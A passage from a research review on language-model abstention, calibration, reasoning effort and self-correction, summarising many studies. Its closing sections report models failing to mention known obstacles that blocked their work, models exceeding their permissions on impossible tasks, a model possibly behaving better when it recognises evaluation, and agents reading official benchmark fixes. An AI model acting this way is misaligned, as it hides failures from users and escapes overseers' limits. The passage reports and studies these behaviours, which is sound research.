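In Xu and colleagues' method, the developer instead chooses what share of questions the system should answer, and the method gives a lower bound on its accuracy. That bound treats accuracy on the calibration questions as the true accuracy, so it is only approximate when there are few of them.

All three methods set the threshold before the system is deployed, so later errors do not change it. Adaptive conformal inference would adjust it after each miss, but would require feedback on which answers were wrong.

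### Whether reasoning training makes models decline less

A model can also decline in its own words, without a threshold. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but doesn't state the dog's weight. They made unanswerable versions of some maths and science questions by deleting everything before the final sentence.

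Two reasoning models recognised on average 24% fewer unanswerable questions than the ordinary models from which developers had trained them. They did worse even in maths and science, the subjects their training had emphasised. Raising the thinking limit of one reasoning model, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention rate on unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

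The likely cause is a reward that gives credit only for right answers, because a guess then sometimes earns credit and "I don't know" never does. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved in the earlier stages and dropped after the stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) likewise report that reinforcement learning can encourage models to guess missing information.

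*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result. It compares seven reasoning models with their ordinary versions, finds the reasoning models worse at abstaining, and attributes this to their reasoning training. These models wrote at least as much thinking on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, so they thought longer without becoming more willing to decline.

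The model often does notice the problem. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, describe reasoning models that state in their thinking that a premise is missing, then invent a convenient assumption and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. Agents showed the same gap between monitoring and control when they kept using a search tool they had labelled useless.

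When Kirichenko and colleagues included the models' thinking in their assessment, they found more expressions of uncertainty but also more false alarms, particularly in s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise itself. A system prompt that described when not to answer worked better, raising abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models with little increase in needless refusals.

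These results are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, who found reasoning models better calibrated than ordinary ones. Yoon and colleagues asked questions that had answers and required models to state their confidence as a number. A model can estimate well how often it solves such questions and still fail to reject one that nobody could solve. Comparisons of this kind also need both a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was built from, so they mostly cover open models and provide little evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

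### How a language model can think longer

Many commercial models have an effort setting, which changes how much thinking they write and, when they work as agents, how much they plan and how many tools they use. With open models, software can also force the thinking to continue. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025) describes the usual method. If the model tries to stop before it reaches a set number of tokens, the software discards the end-of-thinking marker and inserts "Wait". When the model reaches that number, the software inserts the marker.

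Repeated sampling uses the extra computation to generate several separate solutions, as Gu and colleagues do for their vote. When they raised the number of solutions from 4 to 20 in one test, accuracy among the answered questions soon levelled off, but the system could answer more questions at the same error target. Extra computation can therefore recover some of the answers lost to a strict threshold.

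Software could also increase the reasoning budget when the model is more uncertain. This assumes that longer reasoning helps most on the questions where the model is most uncertain. Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models*, using matched questions about probability. Weak evidence in a question did not reliably predict a greater benefit from longer reasoning.

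Models may also write longer reasoning without doing more checking. In Weinberger and Hozez's *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), instructions to think deeply led models to write about 2.2 times as much reasoning on programming tasks, but the typical run contained no more hypotheses, evidence gathering or verification. Asking for several approaches multiplied the reasoning by 2.4 to 7.4, and the success rate fell from 96.5% to 95.2%. The tasks were easy enough to leave little room for improvement, so these results are better evidence of wasted effort than of harm.

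### What the extra thinking gains

The gain from each additional line of thinking varies greatly with the task. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested models that reason about images, first with no thinking and then with thinking of whatever length the models produced. On visual maths problems, R1-VL's score rose from 26.2% to 52.8% with an average of 46 lines of thinking, or nearly 0.6 points per line. On questions about science diagrams, its score rose from 79.6% to 80.3% with about 12 lines, or 0.06 points per line.

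*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1, each additional 500 tokens of thinking at first raised accuracy on competition maths by 3.2 points, but eventually lowered it by a fraction of a point. These figures are inconsistent with the test, however. With 60 problems and one fixed answer to each, accuracy can change only in steps of 1.67 points, but the study gives values such as 37.8% that fall between the steps. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports the general pattern, finding that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

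In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured the dollar cost of running eight current models at different effort settings on maths, science and two kinds of agent work. To isolate wasted effort, they looked at tasks that a model solved at every setting. On such tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased. It wrote more in each call and made about twice as many calls, each of which had to process the growing record of earlier work. Switching thinking off did not always save money. On one set of easy tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.58 times as much with no thinking as with low effort, because it needed four times as many calls.

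Benchmarks can also overstate the benefit of higher effort. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, an agent could find the official fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the extra-high setting. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at the extra-high setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

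### When longer thinking overturns a right answer

Caldarella and colleagues stopped each model's thinking after every line and made it answer immediately, to find out how often it changed a right answer to a wrong one. They count thinking as harmful if any of these early answers was right and the final one was wrong. On the science diagrams, this happened on 3.9% to 7.8% of questions, depending on the model. For R1-VL, it happened on about 16% of the visual maths problems, although thinking still doubled the model's overall score on them.

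Stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by almost 10 points on average across models and benchmarks. No real system could do this, because it would need to know the right answer in advance. The figure also includes lucky guesses along the way. A model guessing at random among four options after each of ten lines would be right at least once 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues doubt that luck explains the effect, since they found it more often when models wrote their own answers (24%) than when they chose from a list (11%), where guessing is easier. Most of the 4,842 failures they analysed came from faulty logic or a misreading of the image, and few from arithmetic.

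Common methods for shortening the thinking removed up to half of the redundant text but did not reduce the number of right answers lost. A useful stopping rule would have to end the thinking when the current answer is right, but many models lack the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether models fail tasks at higher effort settings that they had solved at lower ones. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from high to extra high led to five newly solved tasks and eight new failures, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models tested failed some tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. But each task ran only once per setting, and a follow-up with four runs found such reversals about as often as would be expected by chance. The results show that a user cannot count on the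 highest setting to solve every task that a lower one solved, but they do not show that the extra effort caused the failures.

Wrong answers also tend to have longer reasoning than right ones, as *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports for six sets of maths problems. This correlation is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because hard problems lead to both.

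A review that is too short can do damage. Du and colleagues had models review draft answers by going back to the numbers in the question. On questions that Qwen3-14B could solve from scratch, a review that finished within 40 tokens lost 61 of 63 right answers. With 512 tokens for the review, the larger Gemma 4 31B kept all 72 right answers in a test where the drafts contained corrupted numbers. A quick review is clearly not a safe default, though this comparison does not isolate the effect of length because the models and drafts also differed.

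### Whether longer thinking improves calibration

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Findings of EACL, 2026), Mei, Zhang and colleagues tested four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025, and varied the amount of thinking in two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. According to the abstract, the models become "even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but the detailed results are more mixed, and on average calibration improved as the models thought longer.

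The measure was expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that thinking can help a model work out, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort, and calibration error fell by 5.5. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts that thinking cannot supply if the model never learned them, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose by much more.

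Calibration on GPQA improved because accuracy rose faster than confidence, not because the models became more cautious. If they were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about 5 points, because otherwise their calibration error would have fallen by the full 10.8 points that accuracy gained.

Mei and colleagues also found that confidence in wrong answers rose with longer thinking. This finding is harder to interpret, because the models got different questions wrong at each setting. If longer thinking corrects the mistakes a model was unsure of, its average confidence in the remaining wrong answers will be higher even if its confidence in each of them is unchanged.

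They then tried a method they call introspective uncertainty quantification. A model answers a question and gives its confidence. In a new session, it rereads that reasoning and gives a new confidence without changing the answer. In their example, a model dated an artwork to 1961 with 75% confidence, when the right year was 1969. On rereading its reasoning, it noted that the date was based on rough biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

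When the second request neutrally asked the model to reconsider, average calibration got slightly worse. Asking the model to find flaws improved calibration, most of all on SimpleQA. Hiding the first confidence figure made the second review even more critical, which helped on hard questions but slightly hurt on StrategyQA. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, initially the best calibrated of the four models, became more overconfident.

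Mei and colleagues report calibration and accuracy but not discrimination, so their results do not show whether the second look separates good answers from bad ones or only lowers confidence in all of them.

### Thinking longer because of an earlier error

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model thinks longer about a question after making an error on a different one, which would be the closest equivalent of post-error slowing in people. Research on adjusting how much models think has concentrated on the current question. For example, the survey *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) defines adaptive reasoning as matching effort to features of the input such as difficulty and uncertainty.

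The closest results come from repeated attempts at one task. Sun and colleagues tested a rule that starts at the lowest effort and moves to the highest only if a check shows that the first attempt failed. With this rule, every model solved at least as many tasks on every benchmark as it did when always using the highest effort, and most of the commercial models cost less to run. An error here triggers longer thinking, but the harness applies the rule and starts the next task at low effort again. With a reliable check, a task also counts as solved if either attempt succeeds. Showing that the extra thinking helped, rather than the second chance, would require a comparison with a second attempt at the same low effort.

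Weinberger and Hozez propose training a controller that would adjust effort during a task in response to signals such as test results and repeated commands, but they have not yet evaluated one.

A direct test would compare how long a reasoning model thinks, and how accurately it answers, on the same question after a failure and after a success. Reasoning models resist self-conditioning, so they might show no difference. A harness could create a difference by raising the effort setting for the next few questions after each failure. As with forecast ranges, this should help only if another error is more likely after the first, for example because the user has moved to a subject that the model handles badly.

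## Training experiments: teaching models to doubt in the right places

Thresholds and effort settings leave a model's weights unchanged, but developers can change the weights by training the model to be less confident in answers it is likely to get wrong. Without such training, a model's rating of the effort a task took often predicts failure better than its stated confidence does, as Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found across 12 models in *Beyond Confidence*.

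### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a model has the right answer to 60 of the 100 questions on a test, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. If a right answer gets one point and everything else gets zero, the model scores 60 by declining to answer those 40 and about 70 by guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this kind of grading, declining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

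"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented facts. Training a model to do well on such tests therefore trains it to guess. The paper argues that adding a few tests for invented facts would not change this, because the main benchmarks would still reward guessing.

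They propose stating a confidence threshold and setting a matching penalty for wrong answers, which would reverse the incentive to guess. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, guessing on the 40 unknown questions would earn 10 points and lose 90. This teaches a model whether to answer at one stated threshold. Researchers use a different kind of reward to train a confidence figure that works at any threshold.

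### A reward for honest confidence

A proper scoring rule grades probabilities so that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability it actually believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Take an answer with a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 90%, its penalty is 0.1² = 0.01 when it is right and 0.9² = 0.81 when it is wrong, so the average is

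0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and its penalty is the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If it states 70%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30. In general, a model that states q when the true probability is p has an average penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, the average would be 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the model could lower its penalty by overstating its confidence.

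The Brier score has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. It could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = (1 if right, otherwise 0) − Brier score.

If the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. Some other proper rules would not work. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest model at 50% confidence loses 0.69 on average, more than the half point it can expect for being right, so a deliberately wrong answer would earn a higher reward.

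Because p² is never negative, this reward does not teach a model to decline. The model always answers and gives a confidence score, and a user or harness has to decide when that score is too low.

### What the calibration reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They deleted one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then compared their reward with the ordinary one, which is given only for correct answers, on HotpotQA and on six question sets not used in training.

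| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the model had an AUROC of 0.50 and a calibration error of 37%, equal to its error rate, as one would expect from a model that states 100% confidence in every answer. The new reward almost eliminated the miscalibration on HotpotQA, but accuracy fell by 0.9 points. It also made the model's confidence better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

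The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar questions, where the calibration error was 0.21, seven times the figure on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues also sampled several different answers to the same question. At most one could be right, but the model's confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

The trained model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it gives a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers had the trained model skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

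In one version of the training, Damani and colleagues first had a model trained on maths imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek R1, then applied the calibration reward. This version had the best calibration of all, but its accuracy outside maths was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the imitation stage and 47.8% for the untrained model. The team suspects that the imitation stage made the model forget other skills.

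### Two signals behind trained confidence

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer offer an explanation for why trained confidence gets worse outside the training data. Each of the ten models they trained predicted its probability of answering a multiple-choice question correctly before answering it. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

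The researchers then asked what the predictions were tracking, and compared two candidates. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, from 0 when it spreads them evenly to 1 when it puts everything on one option. The two can come apart completely:

| Probability on the right option | On each of the three wrong options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
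|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In the last row the model is confidently wrong, and its consistency is the same as when it is confidently right.

On questions close to the training data, trained confidence followed accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, trained and tested on arithmetic, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from specialties excluded from training, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model tested on these questions never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of pure chance, although on many of them it reliably chose the same wrong option and its real accuracy was near zero. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine.

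Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model can judge it from its own internal state for any question. Accuracy tracking is more like what an outside observer would learn from watching the model succeed at some topics and fail at others. Accuracy tracking appeared later in training and did not extend far beyond those topics.

Calibration training may miss confident errors because a model learns falsehoods from its training text in the same way as truths. It can be equally confident in both and may have no internal signal that distinguishes them. Training can teach a model that it is bad at a subject such as ophthalmology, but only if the training includes its mistakes in that subject or a similar one. To catch other confident errors, it needs outside information, such as a failed test or a user's correction.

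The experiment's results are somewhat uncertain because the models were small, answered without written reasoning, and made their predictions before answering. Checking a finished answer may reveal more, as it did when Gemma 3 27B rejected about a third of its wrong trivia answers. The added weights that predict accuracy also leave the network unable to answer questions, so a developer would have to keep the original model for that.

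### Matching words to internal confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) aim for what they call faithful calibration, where a model's stated confidence matches its internal confidence. They estimate internal confidence by sampling the model several times and checking how well the responses agree.

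For each question, the model writes several responses and attaches a confidence figure to every sentence. The software scores a response by the share of sentences whose figure is close to the internal confidence. The model also predicts that score. If the actual score is A and the prediction is P, the quality of the self-judgment is

Z = 1 − (P − A)².

Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that score above the average for their question. In this method, an above-average response counts 1 + Z times as much as it otherwise would, where Z is higher the closer the model's predicted score is to the actual score. If the actual score is 0.8, a prediction of 0.9 gives a factor of 1.99 and a prediction of 0.2 gives 1.64. Accurate self-judgment therefore increases the reward for a good response but doesn't make up for a poor one. The reward also includes smaller terms that protect accuracy and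 ordinary calibration.

Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten varied datasets. On their faithfulness measure, where 1 is perfect, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83 when trained with the factor and fell to 0.51 when trained without it. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 with the factor and to 0.77 without it. Neither model became less accurate than it was before training, though Qwen3-8B's accuracy was two points lower with the factor than without it.

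The skill carried over to new subjects unusually well, perhaps because it relies on consistency, a signal that Yax and colleagues found transfers. But the goal is also more modest, since the model only has to report its internal confidence faithfully. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has high internal confidence and should report a high number. The factor had a mixed effect on how well internal confidence matched the truth, improving the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.19 for Qwen3-8B but worsening it from 0.20 to 0.26 for Llama.

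### Predicting how a long task will end

An agent working on a long task sees evidence of its own mistakes, such as a locked door or an empty shelf, and training could teach it to take that evidence into account. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. The main experiment used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and the agent made six attempts at each task. The reward for each step was 1 − (c − Y)², plus small extra terms, where c is the confidence stated at that step and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

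Average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the version of the reward. This was much closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts, and calibration error dropped from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Task success stayed at about 20%. But Hathidara points out that an agent could have achieved much of the calibration improvement by learning that it usually fails and stating the same low confidence at every step.

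To test whether confidence distinguished successful attempts from failed ones, Hathidara compared confidence at the first three steps. Later steps are misleading because failed attempts run longer. Over whole attempts, counting steps predicted failure better than the agent's confidence did. At the early steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 before training to 0.74–0.79 afterwards. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to 56–66%.

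This gain could come from recognising hard tasks or from noticing that a particular attempt is going badly. Hathidara separated the two by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. The AUROC for telling these attempts apart was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 after, with no reliable change. The agent had learned to predict which tasks it would fail from its first step, before it had received any feedback, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. The before-and-after comparison rests on only 7 to 13 tasks for each version of the reward, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

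The reward may favour this result. When all six attempts at a task fail, the agent gets more reward for low confidence at every step, whatever happened along the way. The agent learns to look for signs that an attempt has gone wrong only from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail.

In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent did get better at telling attempts apart. The improvement was largest at the first step, where the AUROC rose by 0.27, but disappeared when Hathidara averaged over whole attempts. An agent that had learned to react to its mistakes should improve more at later steps, since mistakes accumulate as an attempt goes on.

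### Teaching a model to revise its answer

Other researchers have directly trained how models respond to possible errors. In 2024, asking a model to check its work often made its answers worse overall. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash competition maths problems. After every answer, they told it that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. The model corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%.

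Training on examples of good corrections barely helped. When Kumar and colleagues used only successful corrections as examples, the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones. When they added examples in which the first and second answers were both right, it mostly stopped making changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning similarly led to few changes, since a model can earn the full reward by answering correctly the first time and then repeating its answer.

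Their method, SCoRe, works in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and keeps the first close to what the original model would have written, so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (second answer right − first answer right),

where "right" counts as 1 and "wrong" as 0. A repair earns an extra α, spoiling a right answer costs α, and leaving the result unchanged earns no bonus.

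| | First answer right | Second answer right | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Maths, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Programming, before | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Programming, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

In maths, the change in accuracy from the first answer to the second improved by 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The model mainly learned to keep right answers despite a warning that was often false. In programming, where Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, most of the gain came from correcting wrong answers.

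*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews several successors to this approach and concludes that they work because of feedback on outcomes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that ordinary models can also recover from errors that researchers insert into their reasoning, though usually with a loss of accuracy, which suggests that reinforcement learning strengthens an existing ability. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to prefer continuations that correct their own wrong steps over continuations that build on them.

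### Holding and yielding under challenge

SCoRe's warning is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. In practice, the warning is often an objection with reasons, which may be sound or mistaken. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, tested how models handle such objections, using 327 questions and 17 challengers, most of them other language models. Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 53% of the time when it was right and the challenger was wrong, and 84% of the time when the challenger was right. For Gemma-2 9B the figures were 25% and 93%, which is close to giving in to every challenger.

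They retrained both models with SCoRe and split the change in accuracy into the part due to first answers and the part due to decisions under challenge. First answers improved, but decisions did not. The change due to decisions was −1.3 points for Qwen and +0.2 for Gemma.

Their own method has the model write an answer, argue against it in a separate context, judge whether the objection is valid, and then give a final answer. The reward covers the first answer, the judgment and the final answer, and it penalizes the model equally for abandoning a right answer and for refusing a valid correction. With this method, better decisions contributed 11.1 points for Qwen and 14.8 for Gemma. First answers also improved on average across nine public benchmarks.

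The trained models gave way less often to everyone, including challengers who were right. To check that they were not merely stubborn, Abbasloo and Cheng gave the trained and untrained versions identical first answers and objections:

| Model | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right objection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.4% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 89.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 24.8% | 93.2% |
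| Gemma-2 9B, trained | 89.4% | 63.0% |

The average of the two rates rose by 5 points for Qwen and 17 for Gemma, and telling the untrained models to stand by their answers did not produce the same gains. By these rates, training helps Qwen only when fewer than 58% of the objections in such disputes are right, and Gemma only when fewer than 68% are. An agent that receives its objections from a reliable test suite might do better with the untrained model, which gives in more readily.

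The models retained the skill outside the training conditions. On the nine benchmarks, which included maths and programming, the trained models resisted wrong objections from Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 far more often than the untrained models did, and still accepted at least 70% of correct objections. However, part of the gain may be general firmness, because training a variant of Qwen on objections unrelated to the answer still produced nearly half the improvement.

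### Learning to react to the last error

All these methods use errors to change the weights, so in that sense past mistakes make the trained models more cautious, but the models may not react to new ones. Damani and colleagues, like Yax and colleagues, pose each question separately, so their training contains no previous result to react to and can only improve the model's standing estimate of what it is good at. Hathidara's agent had access to its own missteps, but its gains came mostly from judging the task. SCoRe and training on objections teach models to respond to a possible error in the answer under dispute, but neither experiment tested whether the model approaches the next question differently.

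Training with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, could also teach a model to be more cautious after errors. A developer would put a series of questions into one context, show the model whether each answer was right, and score its confidence in the next answer. The penalty is lowest on average when the model's confidence equals its chance of success given everything in the context. The model would therefore score better by lowering its confidence after a failure, but only by as much as that failure makes another more likely.

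Penalizing a model for inaccurate confidence would give it only a weak incentive to become more cautious after errors. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly overall, 76% after a success and 56% after a failure. If it always states 90% confidence, its average squared-error penalty is 0.25. Learning to state 70% every time reduces the penalty to 0.21. Learning to state 76% or 56%, depending on the last result, reduces it only to about 0.20. Training would probably correct the model's general overconfidence long before it taught the model to respond to its latest mistake.

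## Observation of agents at realistic work

Most experiments on language models use short tasks and change one thing at a time. In realistic work, an agent may take hundreds of steps on a single task, and researchers don't control when it makes errors. Observing this work shows what the whole system does after a failure, but it is poor evidence about causes, because task difficulty and context length vary along with the errors. The harness also affects the agent's behavior, and outsiders rarely know everything a company has written into it.

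### Confidence before, during and after a task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) followed coding agents through 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The tasks required changing an average of 107 lines across four files.

For each task, a second agent running on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. Before the work began, it had only the task description and the existing code. During the work, it read the record of what the first agent had done. Afterwards, it saw the proposed change to the code, called the patch. In a final version, it had to search the patch for bugs before giving an estimate. It could read files throughout but could not run the tests.

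The table compares the average estimates with the share of tasks that each model solved:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
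| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

All three models were badly overconfident about finished work, Gemini by 55 percentage points. Before starting a task, Gemini gave estimates that averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks.

The agents' confidence fell during the work, which looks like growing caution, and some fall was justified because their estimates began far too high. But the fall did little to identify the tasks that were going wrong. Kaddour and colleagues report that average confidence on successful tasks stayed within 5 points of average confidence on failed tasks throughout. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on the tasks it solved and by 38 on those it failed, so stopping the runs with the largest drops would, if anything, have discarded the better ones. Gemini is a possible exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during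 the work, although this rests on only 22 successes.

The fall in confidence may have causes other than errors. An agent without a working solution has less time to find one at the three-quarter mark than at the start, and the prompt for the estimates during the work asked about signs of confusion. In the SWE-Bench experiment by Barkan and colleagues, where agents judged their own work as they progressed, the Claude Sonnet models became more confident instead.

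Claude's estimate was 44 points higher for the finished patch than at the three-quarter mark. The reviewer of the patch had not seen the earlier difficulties, so the difference does not mean that one agent regained its confidence. It does show how much evidence of trouble a reviewer can miss by looking only at the result.

### Looking for bugs

A finished patch can also make a task look easier than it was. When an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting in the underlying software. After reading a plausible patch, the reviewer put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. Across all tasks, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews did, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for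 Claude and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance.

Reviewers instructed to find bugs were 13 to 15 points less overconfident. In one case, a one-line fix failed after an ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs had given it 25%, after following the data further and finding that a later step would drop the new field.

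On average, 72 of 100 patches failed. Ordinary reviewers gave about 52 of those 72 (72%) at least a 70% chance of success, and reviewers looking for bugs did so for about 32 (45%). A company that accepted every patch rated 70% or higher would let through many faulty ones, even with the bug-focused review, which cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

The new instructions lowered GPT's confidence by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones. This was a general drop in confidence, and a simple statistical correction of the ordinary estimates gave better calibration. Claude's confidence fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. Claude and Gemini may have become better at finding the bad patches, but the sample is too small to be sure.

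Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

### When work is blocked

The reviewers in this study had no clear error signal because they could not run the tests. When an agent cannot open a file, the error is clear, and the cautious response is to tell the user. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

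OpenAI's safety report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes the omitted obstacles as "known". If that is right, the models noticed the obstacles but did not report them, so the failure was in control rather than monitoring. The user then receives work that seems complete and has no reason to check it. The success of the added instructions suggests that the models could report obstacles but often did not by default. It does not show that they had become more cautious, since Moon's experiments found that wording alone can greatly change how often a model abstains.

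OpenAI also tests whether a model that is stuck will exceed its permissions. It built one such test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds the limits set for it. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra often recognises when it is being evaluated, so it may be less restrained in ordinary use.

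These tests concern honesty and permission. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, lists a test with a broken search tool under deceptive interactions with users. A model could pass by admitting that its search had failed, without being any more cautious on the next task.

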